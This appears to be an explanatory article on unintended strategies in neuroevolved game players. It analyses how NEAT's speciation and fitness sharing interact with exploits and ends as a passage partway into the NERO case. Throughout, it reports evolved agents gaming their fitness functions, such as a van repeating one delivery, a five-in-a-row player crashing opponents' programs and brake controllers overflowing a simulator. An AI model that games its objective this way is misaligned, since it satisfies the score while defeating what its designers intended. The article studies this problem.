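# Unintended strategies in evolved game players, and whether diversity maintenance prevents them

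## Evolved game players and unintended strategies

Neuroevolution trains artificial neural networks by evolutionary search. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using adjustable numbers called weights. A program starts with many networks, tests them on a task, keeps the ones that did best, varies them at random and tests again. The method needs no examples of correct behaviour, only a number that measures success, and games provide one. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) surveys networks evolved to play checkers, Go, *Ms. Pac-Man*, car races and first-person shooters.

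Some evolved players reach high scores in ways their designers did not want, such as by crashing an opponent's program, looping for endless points or triggering a bug in the game. Some of these failures happen because the search settled too early on a trick, and a more varied population would have gone on to find something better. In other cases, a better search makes the trick more likely.

### How evolution produces a player

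The search works on genomes, encodings from which the program can build a network. In the simplest case, the experimenter fixes the network's structure and a genome is the list of its weights. A population is a set of genomes, usually random at the start. To evaluate a genome, the program builds its network and lets it play. At each step the network receives a description of the situation, such as the pixels on the screen or the distances to nearby walls, and returns a move. When the game ends, the program uses a rule called the fitness function to compute a single number, the genome's fitness. In most game experiments, fitness is the score or something close to it. Risi and Togelius list such measures as the kill count in the shooter *Quake II*, the distance driven in a car race and the time a team keeps the ball in a soccer exercise.

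The program then selects parents, favouring genomes with high fitness. Mutation changes some of a parent's weights at random, and crossover builds a child from the weights of two parents. The children replace low-scoring genomes, completing one generation, and the program repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. *Introduction*, the first chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), describes a version with 100 sets of weights, in which the program keeps the best 20 and breeds 80 replacements from them. At the end, experimenters usually report the champion, the candidate with the highest raw fitness.

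An invented game, Courier, is small enough to follow by hand. The player drives a delivery van for at most 200 ticks of a clock. Eight houses need a parcel: three near the depot and five across a river, which the van can cross by a bridge. Each delivery earns 10 points. When all eight houses have their parcels the game ends, and every tick left on the clock earns 1 point. Four networks, each with only three weights, play one game:

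| Player | Weights | Score | Outcome of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, −0.7, 0.4 | 0 | discarded |
| B | 0.8, 0.2, −0.3 | 20 | parent |
| C | −0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0 | discarded |
| D | 0.4, −0.1, 0.5 | 10 | parent |

Crossover gives a child, E, the first weight from B and the other two from D, and mutation then changes its last weight from 0.5 to 0.1. A second child, F, is a copy of B with its middle weight mutated from 0.2 to 0.3. The new generation (B, D, E and F) plays and scores 20, 10, 30 and 10. E is now the champion because it reached all three houses near the depot, and E and B become the next parents. The program never examined how E earned its 30 points, and the scoring rule is the only part of this loop that reflects what the designers want.

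### An exploit and three things that resemble it

Suppose the experimenters run Courier several times, for a thousand generations each. In one run the population keeps the strategy E began with, in which the van serves the three nearby houses, scores 30 and stops. Crossing the river would score more, but it takes several changes at once (turning towards the bridge, staying on it, finding the houses beyond), and a van with only some of them ends up in the water with 10 or 20 points. The population has reached a local optimum, a strategy that small changes cannot improve although better strategies exist. Courier's score is also a deceptive fitness function, meaning that following increases in fitness leads the search away from the best solution. Here, the easy points near the depot draw the population away from the bridge. In *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, a later chapter of the textbook,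 Risi, Tang and colleagues describe deception as a landscape whose highest peaks lie behind valleys. They distinguish it from a flat landscape, where many behaviours earn the same fitness and the search has no increases to follow.

In another run, the van serves all eight houses in 180 ticks and scores 100. But the houses were in the same places in every evaluation, and the network produces the same sequence of turns whatever its sensor inputs. If the experimenters move the houses, the van scores 10. The network has overfitted, which means that its fitness depends on the particular start, map or opponent used in the evaluation.

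Luck on a single trial can mislead selection in the same way. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, also from the textbook, describes a simulated two-legged walker that must cross random terrain. When each candidate's fitness came from one terrain, the best walker averaged about 220 to 230 points over 100 new terrains. Averaging fitness over 16 terrains required 16 times as many trial runs, but the final walker averaged over 300 points, the threshold for solving the task.

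In another run, the van loads several parcels at once, finishes in 120 ticks and scores 160. The designers had assumed one parcel per trip, but their rules never required it, and they are glad to learn of the better method. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) call such results legitimate solutions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers. In one of their examples, digital organisms (self-copying computer programs) had to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best of them to overshoot by one step and receive a small penalty. But one run produced an organism that counted its steps, stopped exactly at the end and got a perfect score.

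The last run scores 900 because the van repeatedly delivers the same parcel, picking it up from the doorstep each time. Reaching the first house takes 20 ticks and each repeat takes two, so the van makes 90 deliveries in the remaining 180 ticks. Seven houses never get a parcel. This is an exploit, which means behaviour that follows the scoring rule and earns high fitness, but in a way the designers of the game or experiment would reject.

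Moving the houses distinguishes the exploit from overfitting, because the doorstep loop works on any map. The distinction is less clear in real experiments. Lehman and colleagues describe networks that had to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were edible and which were poisonous. Because the experimenters had always alternated food and poison, networks evolved that ignored the objects and just ate after poison and abstained after food. This behavior was both an exploit of the experiment and overfitting to a fixed sequence.

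Whether an unintended strategy is an exploit or a welcome surprise depends on what the designers would accept, so no test on the game can tell the two apart. Designers sometimes have to examine a solution closely before they can decide. When Babak Hodjat tested a platform for distributed evolution on a signal-routing problem, it returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but they checked every possible case and found that the solutions handled all of them correctly. The solutions needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. Lehman and colleagues count this among the results that exceeded expectations, although a stricter experimenter might have objected to the reliance on a hidden detail of the software.

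### What a better search does to each

A behaviour is an exploit if the designers would reject it, and a local optimum if no neighbouring strategy is fitter, so it can be both. Suppose a repeat delivery in Courier earned 1 point instead of 10. The doorstep loop would then earn 99 points (10 for the first delivery and 89 for the repeats). The designers would still reject it, but honest play with several parcels per trip would score 61 points more. Mixing the two wouldn't help either, because a repeat would gain 1 point and use up two ticks worth 2 points.

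Under that amended rule, a population caught in the loop needs a better search. Wider exploration could lead some vans to deliver honestly, and selection would then favour them. Under the original rule, a better search does harm because it is better at finding the loop, which scores 900 points, while honest play could score no more than 280 even if deliveries took no time. Let f(u) be the fitness of the unwanted behaviour and f(a) that of the best acceptable play. Better search can move the population away from the unwanted behaviour if f(u) is smaller than f(a), but tends to find that behaviour sooner if f(u) is larger. In the second case, only a change to the game, the fitness function or the rule for choosing the final player can make acceptable play win.

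"Tends to" is needed because an exploit may exist only in a part of the game that few candidates reach, so a weak search can look safe. The population that stopped improving at 30 points near the depot never discovered the doorstep loop, so its designers might conclude that their scoring rule was sound.

Lens design offers a real case of the harmful kind. A study using a non-evolutionary optimiser had identified two families of lens systems as probably optimal. Lehman and colleagues recount that Gagné and co-workers then used evolution to find a design that outperformed them by a factor of two on the stated measure. It met every formal specification but was unusable, because one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. This is a single comparison that wasn't set up to test the argument, but it fits.

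### What the anecdotes can establish

Much of the evidence for unintended strategies comes from Lehman and colleagues' collection, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2020. The organisers sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors of each selected story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. The paper is presented as a fact-checked record of stories that had previously spread mostly by word of mouth.

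The organisers found that the anecdotes fell roughly into four categories. The first is misspecified fitness functions, which reward something other than what the experimenter intended. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The second, "unintended debugging", covers results that depend on faults in software or hardware. Robert Feldt's evolved brake controllers for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle stop. The third is results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, such as the step-counting organism. The fourth, convergence with biology, includes the parasites that arose in Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. These parasites saved space by running their neighbours' copying code.

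Most, but not all, of the cases in the first two categories are exploits. In one story under unintended debugging, a software fault had disabled a robot arm's main motor. The evolved controller whipped the elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot, and it reached the target as the task required, which few designers would call cheating. The collection's three cases from games (a five-in-a-row contest, the robot-training game *NERO* and the Atari game *Q\*bert*) are also listed under unintended debugging, and all three are exploits in the full sense.

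This is strong evidence that exploits occur, because the experimenters describe what they saw themselves, often explaining the mechanism and sometimes including video. It also shows that exploits occur in very different settings, from physics simulations to program repair.

The organisers call the collection a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the 32 cases cannot show how often unintended strategies occur. Striking stories were more likely to be submitted, which exaggerates the phenomenon, but researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, which hides it. Surprise is also subjective, and many of these results look predictable in hindsight. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common rather than exceptional. They may well be right, but the collection cannot establish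 this, and they propose a survey of practitioners as a next step.

Even a good survey would not show which algorithms are more prone to exploits, because the anecdotes come from different methods, tasks and decades. Testing whether some feature of a search makes exploits rarer would require running the search with and without that feature, on the same game and with the same fitness function, and inspecting what the champions do.

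### Keeping a population varied

Diversity maintenance is any rule that stops a population from becoming copies of its current best member. The small Courier example already shows this danger, since after two rounds of selection both parents, E and B, have 0.8 as their first weight and only mutation can bring back another value. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) calls this premature convergence when it happens before the population has explored properly. Some countermeasures reject duplicates or divide the population into islands that exchange occasional migrants. Fitness sharing lowers the fitness of candidates that resemble many others. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a 2002 method that evolves both the structure and the weights of networks, groups similar genomes into species and uses fitness sharing among them. According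 to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, by Risi, Tang and colleagues, a population without such species easily gets stuck at a local optimum.

Players with different genomes (genotypic diversity) may not play differently (behavioural diversity). *Searching for / utilizing diversity* explains that two genomes can list the same neurons in a different order, so they look entirely different but produce identical networks. Conversely, a small genetic change can make a robot turn left instead of right.

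Not every rule that adds variety helps, and Sudholt surveys mathematical proofs of this on a simple test problem. Candidates are strings of *n* zeros and ones, and fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. This gives two equal peaks, all ones and all zeros, as far apart as possible. With a small population and no diversity rule, the expected time to find both peaks is at least of the order nⁿ steps. Banning duplicate genomes barely changes that (the order is then nⁿ⁻¹), because near-copies of the first peak displace candidates on the other hill just as exact copies did. Deterministic crowding, in which a child can replace only its own parent, finds both peaks quickly. Each line of descent climbs its own hill, and with ten lines the final population holds both peaks with a probability of at least 99.8 per cent.

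In that problem, both peaks are equally acceptable. If one peak represented intended play and a taller one represented an exploit, crowding could preserve candidates on both, but the highest-scoring candidate would still be an exploit. Evolved game players offer a practical test of whether diversity maintenance, especially NEAT's combination of speciation and fitness sharing, makes exploits less likely or mainly helps the search reach whatever the score rewards most.

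## Speciation and fitness sharing in NEAT

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced species in NEAT to protect networks with new structure, not to prevent exploits. A network usually plays worse just after it gains a connection or a neuron, because the new weights have had no time to improve. Ordinary selection would delete the network before the addition became useful. NEAT, which they described in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), divides the population into species so that a changed network competes mainly with networks of similar structure. Its weights then get some generations to improve before it has to match the best of the population.

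In principle, speciation and fitness sharing should also protect players that don't use an exploit from being displaced by high-scoring players that do. How well this works depends on how NEAT measures similarity and divides the next generation among species.

### Growing networks and numbering their genes

A NEAT genome is mainly a list of connection genes. Each gene specifies the two neurons it joins and holds a weight, an on/off switch and an innovation number. In the first generation, every input connects directly to the outputs, with no hidden neurons (neurons between inputs and outputs), so the networks differ only in their random weights. The networks then grow through two kinds of mutation. One adds a connection between two unconnected neurons. The other inserts a neuron into an existing connection by switching off the old gene and adding two new ones. The connection into the new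 neuron gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly.

NEAT numbers genes in the order they arise. If the newest gene is number 6, the next added connection gets number 7, and inserting a neuron after that adds two connection genes, numbered 8 and 9. Children inherit these numbers unchanged, so two genes with the same number have the same origin.

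Suppose two networks contain the same three hidden neurons, but one genome lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. Crossing them by position can produce C, B, C, which lacks A. NEAT makes crossover workable by matching genes by innovation number instead of position. The child inherits each matching gene from either parent at random and takes unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

### Compatibility distance

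The numbers also give NEAT its measure of how different two genomes are. An unmatched gene is disjoint if its number falls within the range of the other genome's numbers, and excess if it falls beyond that range. Let E be the number of excess genes, D the number of disjoint genes, W the average weight difference between matching genes and N the number of genes in the larger genome. The compatibility distance is

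δ = c1·E/N + c2·D/N + c3·W

The coefficients c1, c2 and c3 set how much each part counts. Stanley and Miikkulainen used 1, 1 and 0.4 in most of their experiments, with a population of 150. They allowed N to be 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 genes.

If one genome has genes 1 to 5 and 8, and another has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10, then genes 6, 7 and 8 are disjoint, and genes 9 and 10 are excess. If the weights of the matching genes differ by 0.5 on average and N is 1, the distance is 2 + 3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 5.2.

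The program compares each new genome with one representative of each existing species, in order. The representative is a random member of that species from the previous generation. The genome joins the first species whose representative is closer than a threshold, δt, which was usually 3.0. If no representative is close enough, the genome starts a new species. The pair above would therefore belong to different species.

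With these settings, differences in structure easily put small genomes into separate species, but differences in weights alone hardly ever do. Three unmatched genes and any difference in weights are enough to separate two genomes, and adding one neuron and one connection creates three new genes. Without unmatched genes, the weights would have to differ by more than 7.5 on average. Changed weights can therefore make a network play quite differently while it stays in its parents' species.

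If the program does divide by N, two large genomes can never reach a threshold of 3 through structure alone. They have at most 2N genes between them, so the structural terms can add up to no more than 2. The experimenter therefore has to adjust the settings to the networks, and *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution* (2020) warns that poor coefficients can harm performance. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004), Stanley and Miikkulainen's paper on robot duels, describes a way to avoid choosing the threshold by hand. The experimenter sets a target number of species, and the program raises the threshold when there are too many and lowers it when there are too few.

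### Sharing fitness within a species

NEAT relies on fitness sharing to stop one group of genomes from taking over, since grouping alone doesn't prevent it. The method is older than NEAT. *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) traces the idea to John Holland and credits the improved version to Goldberg and Richardson's *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization* (1987). Fitness sharing is modelled on an ecological niche, where animals that live on the same food have to divide it. Goldberg and Richardson's rule divides each candidate's fitness by a count of its neighbours. An identical candidate adds 1 to the count, a less similar one adds less, and one beyond a chosen distance adds nothing.

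NEAT uses an all-or-nothing version. The adjusted fitness of candidate i is

f′i = fi / Σ sh(δ(i,j))

where the sum runs over every candidate j in the population, including i itself, and sh is 1 if the distance between i and j is within the threshold and 0 if it is not. Because the species already group genomes by this threshold, the sum comes down to the number of members in i's species. NEAT then gives each species a number of offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' adjusted fitnesses.

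That rule has a simple consequence. Take a species with n members and raw fitnesses f1 to fn. Each member's adjusted fitness is its raw fitness divided by n, so the sum is (f1 + … + fn)/n, which is the species' mean raw fitness. In a population of P places,

places for a species = P × (its mean raw fitness) / (the sum of all the species' means)

The number of offspring a species gets does not depend on its size. A species of 100 and a species of 5 get equal numbers of offspring if their members score equally well on average. *Spectrum-Diverse Neuroevolution with Unified Neural Models* (2019) gives the rule in this form. *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers* (2025) gives an equivalent rule, in which a species grows if its average adjusted fitness is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below.

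After assigning each species a quota of offspring, the program deletes the lowest-scoring members of each species and breeds from the rest. The offspring replace the whole population, except that the best network in any species with more than five members survives unchanged. Fitness sharing divides the fitness of every member of a species by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking within the species.

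### When sharing holds two peaks

Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, prove when fitness sharing can keep a population on two peaks at once. They use the problem from Sudholt's survey, which has two equal peaks, the string of all ones and the string of all zeros. At each step, their algorithm creates one child, computes every individual's shared fitness and deletes the individual with the lowest.

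With at least three members in the population, this algorithm always finds both peaks, in an expected time of order μ*n* log *n*, where μ is the population size and *n* the length of the strings. The members may all climb the same hill at first. But once two reach the top, they reduce each other's shared fitness so much that a candidate further down the slope can survive despite its lower raw fitness. The population then spreads downhill, crosses the valley and climbs the other side. If the population has only two members, they end on the same peak with a probability above one half, and finding the other peak then takes an expected time of at least order *n* to the power *n*/2.

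Even a larger population can fail if it produces too many children at once. Oliveto and colleagues ran the algorithm with 12 members on strings of 100 digits. It found both peaks in every run with up to five children per step, in about 74 per cent of runs with ten, and in none with twelve. When a cluster produces many copies at once, the shared fitness of all its members falls, and the whole cluster can die out. NEAT replaces nearly the whole population in each generation, but it should be less exposed to this problem. It gives each species a quota instead of ranking all candidates by shared fitness, so an overcrowded species shrinks rather than disappearing all at once.

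NEAT is more vulnerable to a badly chosen distance threshold. The proof measures distance by the number of ones in a string, which is also what fitness depends on. When Oliveto and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two strings differ, but kept the threshold at *n*/2, populations of five or more failed in every run. Two random strings differ in about half their positions, so the members hardly shared fitness. Doubling the threshold restored most of the successes for populations that bred one child at a time. NEAT also compares genomes, so its threshold has to be right for the same reason. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of threshold the major flaw of fitness sharing, since it requires knowing in advance how far apart the peaks are.

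### A much taller peak

The theorem covers peaks of equal height, but a troublesome exploit scores more than honest play. For unequal peaks, Sareni and Krähenbühl test against an ideal population divided in proportion to the peaks' heights. NEAT's quota follows the same principle, so an exploit that scores 20 times as much as honest play gets 20 times as many places in the population.

The following calculation is hypothetical. A population has 150 places and three species. Two play as intended, with mean scores of 100 and 120, and the third uses an exploit and has a mean score of 2,000. The means add up to 2,220, so the first species gets 150 × 100/2,220, or about 7 places. The last column shows what happens if mutation later splits the exploiters into nine species with the same mean score.

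| Players | Mean score | Places if the exploiters form one species | Places if they form nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest species 1 | 100 | about 7 | about 1 |
| Honest species 2 | 120 | about 8 | about 1 |
| Exploiters | 2,000 | about 135 | about 148 |

In the one-species case, sharing does protect honest play. Suppose each group starts with 50 members and the program allocates offspring in proportion to raw fitness, without sharing. The next generation also divides into about 7, 8 and 135. But a group's quota now depends on its size as well as its mean score, so the largest group's advantage compounds, and one generation later the two honest groups together get less than one place. With sharing, they stay at 7 and 8 as long as the mean scores stay the same, which leaves 15 honest players who can go on improving.

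The protection honest species get depends on the scale of the score. If the exploit scored 15,000, the first honest species' share would be less than one place. The experimenter can also change the shares by rescaling the scores, even if their order stays the same. Stanley and Miikkulainen squared the fitness in one of their tests to reward networks close to a solution more. In the example, if every member of a species had the species' mean score, squaring the scores would leave the two honest species with less than one place between them, while taking square roots would leave them with about 48. Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that if the scaling is too strong, "super-individuals" can dominate the population and make it converge too early. An exploit with a very high score can have the same effect without any scaling.

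### How one exploit can fill many species

The nine-way split in the table is possible because NEAT compares genomes without measuring how the networks play. Innovation numbers make the comparison more sensible, but networks that play identically can still be put in different species. NEAT gives two copies of a new structure the same number only if they arise in the same generation. Suppose two exploiters insert a neuron into the same connection one generation apart. Their networks have the same structure and may play identically, but each has two genes with numbers that the other lacks. If the genomes are small, these four unmatched genes are enough to put them in different species.

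Splitting benefits any group that does it, including honest players. If each of the two honest species split into nine while the exploiters stayed together, honest players would hold about 75 of the 150 places. But a larger group has more chances to split. In their smaller populations, Stanley and Miikkulainen gave each child a 3 per cent chance of a new neuron and a 5 per cent chance of a new connection. At those rates, 135 exploiters would produce about 11 new structures per generation, and 15 honest players would produce about one.

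A target number of species can make the imbalance worse or limit it. If the target is eleven and the population has only three species, the program keeps lowering the threshold until more appear, and most of the genomes it can divide into new species are exploiters. If the target is three, the threshold rises whenever the exploiters start to split. It may rise so far, though, that honest players and exploiters fall into one species.

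Once the exploiters hold nine species, each honest species has about one place in the population, which is too few for NEAT to copy its best member unchanged. The species may then lose its best strategy, which can survive only in a child that mutation has usually altered. A distance based on behaviour, like those used in novelty search, would avoid splitting the exploiters into separate species, because it would count all players that use the same trick as alike.

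An exploit can also begin inside a species whose members use the intended strategy, and fitness sharing doesn't protect against it there. Suppose a species has 50 such players, who average 100 points, and a weight mutation leads one of them to an exploit worth 2,000. The mutation hardly changes the compatibility distance, so the exploiter stays in the species and raises its mean to 138. The species is then allotted more offspring, and the exploiter scores far above the other members. Its descendants can replace them in a few generations without any competition between species.

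### Species that stop improving

NEAT also removes species that seem unlikely to improve. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's experiments, a species could no longer reproduce if its best score had not improved for 15 generations. This rule makes room for newer strategies, but it can also eliminate a species that plays as intended and is only on a plateau. In Courier, a species stuck at 30 points near the depot would be removed if it needed more than 15 generations to evolve the ability to cross the river.

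The rule applies to exploits as well. Courier's doorstep loop cannot earn more than 900 points, so a species of perfect loopers would also be barred from breeding after 15 generations without improvement. In games where honest play has a maximum score but the exploit can keep collecting points, the exploiters keep improving and the rule removes their rivals. Splitting also helps a group avoid the rule, because a new species starts its count of generations without improvement from zero. In the rare cases when the whole population had not improved for more than 20 generations, only the top two species could breed, and both could be exploit species if the exploiters had already split.

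Stanley and Miikkulainen plotted the species in one typical run. The plot is weak evidence of how long weaker species last beside a far stronger one, because the run ended soon after the winning species pulled ahead. When it ended, after 29 generations, the winning species had only 38 of the 150 networks, and most of the species that had fallen far behind around generation 21 were still there. But a species that last improved in generation 21 would have been safe from the 15-generation rule until generation 36.

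Species turnover appears to be higher in longer runs. *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (2025) tracked species in populations of 300 that evolved for 200 generations on each task. Under standard NEAT, species constantly appeared and disappeared. Stagnation is only one possible cause, and none of these species was competing with a known exploit.

### Choosing the champion

Even if the honest species survive, the champion in the example is still an exploiter, whether honest play holds 15 places or 2, because only raw fitness determines the champion.

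Adjusted fitness would be no better as a criterion. It is useful for sharing out places, but it indicates almost nothing about which player is best. In the one-species case, the average members of the three species have adjusted fitnesses of about 14, 15 and 15 (100/7, 120/8 and 2,000/135). These are nearly equal because each species' size is proportional to its mean score, so dividing by size cancels the difference.

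Experimenters can require the champion to pass an additional test. In the hardest task in their 2002 paper, Stanley and Miikkulainen accepted a network only if it also succeeded from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. Such a test can catch overfitting, but an exploit such as Courier's doorstep loop would pass it. Speciation provides alternatives to the champion. An experimenter who watched the best network of every species could notice the exploit and choose a player that didn't use it, if the population still contained one.

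### NEAT without species

The best-known evidence for speciation comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Stanley and Miikkulainen ran theirs on a simulated cart with two hinged poles, one ten times as long as the other. The network receives the positions and velocities of the cart and poles and pushes the cart back and forth to keep both poles up. Fitness is the number of time steps before a pole falls or the cart leaves the track. A run succeeds when a network lasts 100,000 steps, or half an hour of simulated time.

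If a population starts with minimal networks and has no speciation, new structure dies out and the networks never grow. The runs without speciation therefore had to start with random networks of 1 to 10 hidden neurons instead. Stanley and Miikkulainen also tested this random start with speciation.

| Version | Runs | Average evaluations in successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 120 | 3,600 | 0 |
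| Random start, with species | 20 | 23,033 | 1 (5%) |
| Random start, no species | 20 | 25,600 | 5 (25%) |

The version of NEAT without species needed seven times as many evaluations as full NEAT and failed in a quarter of its runs. But it also started at random, and most of the slowdown appeared in a version that started the same way and kept its species. Removing the species from that version raised the average number of evaluations by only 11 per cent.

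The averages leave out failed runs, which favours the version that failed more often. If each failure counts as 150,000 evaluations (1,000 generations of 150 networks), the averages become about 29,400 with species and 56,700 without. This difference is larger, but it depends on only five failures without species and one with. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 per cent of the time.

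Speciation probably does more for NEAT than this comparison suggests, because it lets the search start with small networks. Stanley and Miikkulainen found that without speciation, the population settled within 10 generations on whatever structure did best at the start. That structure typically had about five hidden neurons, and so more weights to tune than the task required.

Results on a harder version of the task, which hides the velocities, fit the idea that diversity helps a search escape local optima. NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations on average, while Enforced Subpopulations, a rival method that evolves networks of a fixed structure, needed 169,466. Enforced Subpopulations got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution, while NEAT never did. Apart from the restarts, the two were about equally fast. Stanley and Miikkulainen conclude that NEAT is more reliable at avoiding deception.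 However, the two methods differ in much more than speciation, so the advantage can't be attributed to speciation alone.

These experiments measure how quickly and reliably a search reaches a high score, but not exploitation, because nobody sorted the successful controllers into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### The missing experiment

A brief search of preprints for experiments that remove speciation found none through 2026 that also counted how many champions use an exploit. The search terms didn't include exploits by name, so such a test may exist. The studies found had other aims. *Improving Neuroevolution Using Island Extinction and Repopulation* (2020), for example, uses NEAT's speciation as a benchmark for a method that divides the population into islands.

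The 2002 paper does describe one unwanted strategy, in the version of the pole task with hidden velocities. The designers wanted networks that work out the missing velocities, but a network can instead keep the poles up by moving the cart quickly back and forth so that the poles wiggle. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had introduced a fitness function in 1996 to prevent this. It gives 10 per cent of its weight to the time the poles stay up and 90 per cent to a term that rises as the cart and the long pole move less during the last 100 steps. That term is zero for any network that fails before step 100.

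Stanley and Miikkulainen used this function because the two methods they compared NEAT with had also used it. The same penalty applied to all three methods, so the comparison could not show whether NEAT's species would have made the wiggling less likely without it.

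## Early cases: five-in-a-row and NERO

Two early exploits come from the University of Texas at Austin. In 1997, an evolved five-in-a-row player won games by crashing its opponents' programs. A few years later, during work on the video game *NERO*, simulated robots evolved a way to walk up walls they were supposed to go around. Each system had its own method of keeping its population varied, and the exploits arose anyway. Nobody ran either system without diversity maintenance for comparison, so these cases cannot show whether it made exploits rarer.

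### A winning move on an infinite board

Miikkulainen's graduate course in artificial intelligence ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row, an extended form of noughts and crosses, played on a board with no edges. Lehman and colleagues report that students could use any technique and that most submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was a neural network evolved with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), following an approach researchers had used for Othello. The network took the board as input and gave its move as output.

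That output is harder to design for a board without edges. Othello has 64 squares, and the network in an earlier Othello experiment ranked the available moves within a conventional search and selected which ones the search should drop, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David E. Moriarty*. It therefore did not have to name a square. The five-in-a-row network had to specify a location that could be any distance away, so its designer used output units with an exponential activation function. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x and returns eˣ.

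Suppose this output is the distance from the centre of the board, measured in squares. The move is about 3 squares away if x is 1, 20 if x is 3, and about 22,000 if x is 10. Each increase of 1 in x multiplies the distance by about 2.7, so mutating a few weights can turn an ordinary move into one thousands of squares away.

The opponents' programs kept the board in memory and enlarged their stored copy whenever a move fell outside it. If a program uses one byte per square and the new move is 22,000 squares away in both directions, the rectangle between the centre and that move takes up almost 500 megabytes. An ordinary desktop computer in 1997 had far less memory, so the opponents' programs ran out and crashed, which forfeited the match. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have had no trouble, since it would have added just two large numbers to the list.

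Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved player often won by immediately placing a distant stone. The stone didn't help it get five in a row, and the wins depended on a weakness in the opponents' code. The player had overfitted to those opponents, because a program that stored the board differently would have survived the move and gained a free turn.

A more thorough search would not have removed this exploit, because a win by forfeit counted as much as any other win. Against an opponent that always crashes in response, the distant move wins every game, so no honest strategy can do better. A player can also combine the move with honest skill. Suppose half the opponents crash when they face a distant move, and a good player would beat 60 per cent of either half without it. If the same player opens with a distant move, it wins every game against the half that crash. The lost turn might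 reduce its success against the others to 50 per cent, but it would win 75 per cent of games overall. If the lost turn always lowers success against the others by 10 percentage points, the distant move increases total wins as long as honest play would win less than 90 per cent of games.

The exploit may also have been easier to find than a first win by normal play. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the fitness function, but wins evidently counted towards it. A network with random weights would rarely beat a search program at five-in-a-row, so most early networks that played normally would have lost every game and scored equally badly. An early network that happened to produce one very large output could win immediately.

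### Varied neurons, identical openings

SANE evolves single neurons, whereas most neuroevolution methods evolve whole networks. Each genome specifies one hidden neuron's connections to inputs and outputs, and their weights. The program builds a network from a few randomly chosen neurons, tests it, and repeats this many times. A neuron's fitness is the average score of the networks it joined, and the program breeds from the neurons with the highest averages.

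This keeps neurons varied because a network usually needs neurons that do different things. Suppose each network has two neurons, each good at either attack or defence. A network with one of each scores 10, and one with two of the same kind scores 4. If 80 per cent of the population are attack neurons, an attack neuron mostly joins others like itself and averages 5.2 points, while a defence neuron usually joins an attack neuron and averages 8.8. Selection therefore favours defence neurons until the two kinds are equally common. NEAT's fitness sharing also favours rare types but, unlike SANE, needs a measure of distance and a threshold.

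Moriarty and Miikkulainen argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* (1996) that this arrangement promotes cooperation and specialisation and discourages convergence to suboptimal solutions. On a pole-balancing task, SANE produced effective networks 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, an older method of learning by trial and error. It was also twice as fast as Q-learning, another such method, and GENITOR, a rival form of neuroevolution. These results suggest that SANE was good at finding high scores, and crashing the opponent was one way to get a high score in the five-in-a-row contest.

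The population of neurons can stay varied while nearly every network uses the exploit. Suppose each network has eight neurons, and one neuron with very large output weights is enough to produce the distant move. If 30 per cent of the neurons are like this, about 94 per cent of randomly assembled networks contain at least one. The other 70 per cent of neurons can be very diverse and still have almost no influence on how the networks open the game.

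Selection would remove these ordinary neurons only slowly. Each one joins seven others in a network, and 92 per cent of the time at least one of the seven produces the distant move. An ordinary neuron therefore shares in nearly as many forfeits as a neuron that causes them. SANE rewards a neuron for what its networks achieve, which preserves useful differences between neurons but does not change how much a forfeit is worth.

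The account is good evidence of what happened but gives little detail about how. Miikkulainen, who taught the course, and Moriarty, who developed SANE with him, are among the anecdote collection's co-authors. However, the collection appeared more than 20 years after the contest, and its account omits the population size, the number of runs, the training opponents and how closely the student's entry followed the published version of SANE.

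### Training robots in *NERO*

In *NERO* (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), the player trains a team of simulated robots and then sends them to fight a team that another player has trained. It was a larger project, and its designers published a full description of how it worked. The game came out in June 2005, and *The NERO Video Game*, by Stanley, Karpov and colleagues, reports that players had downloaded it more than 50,000 times.

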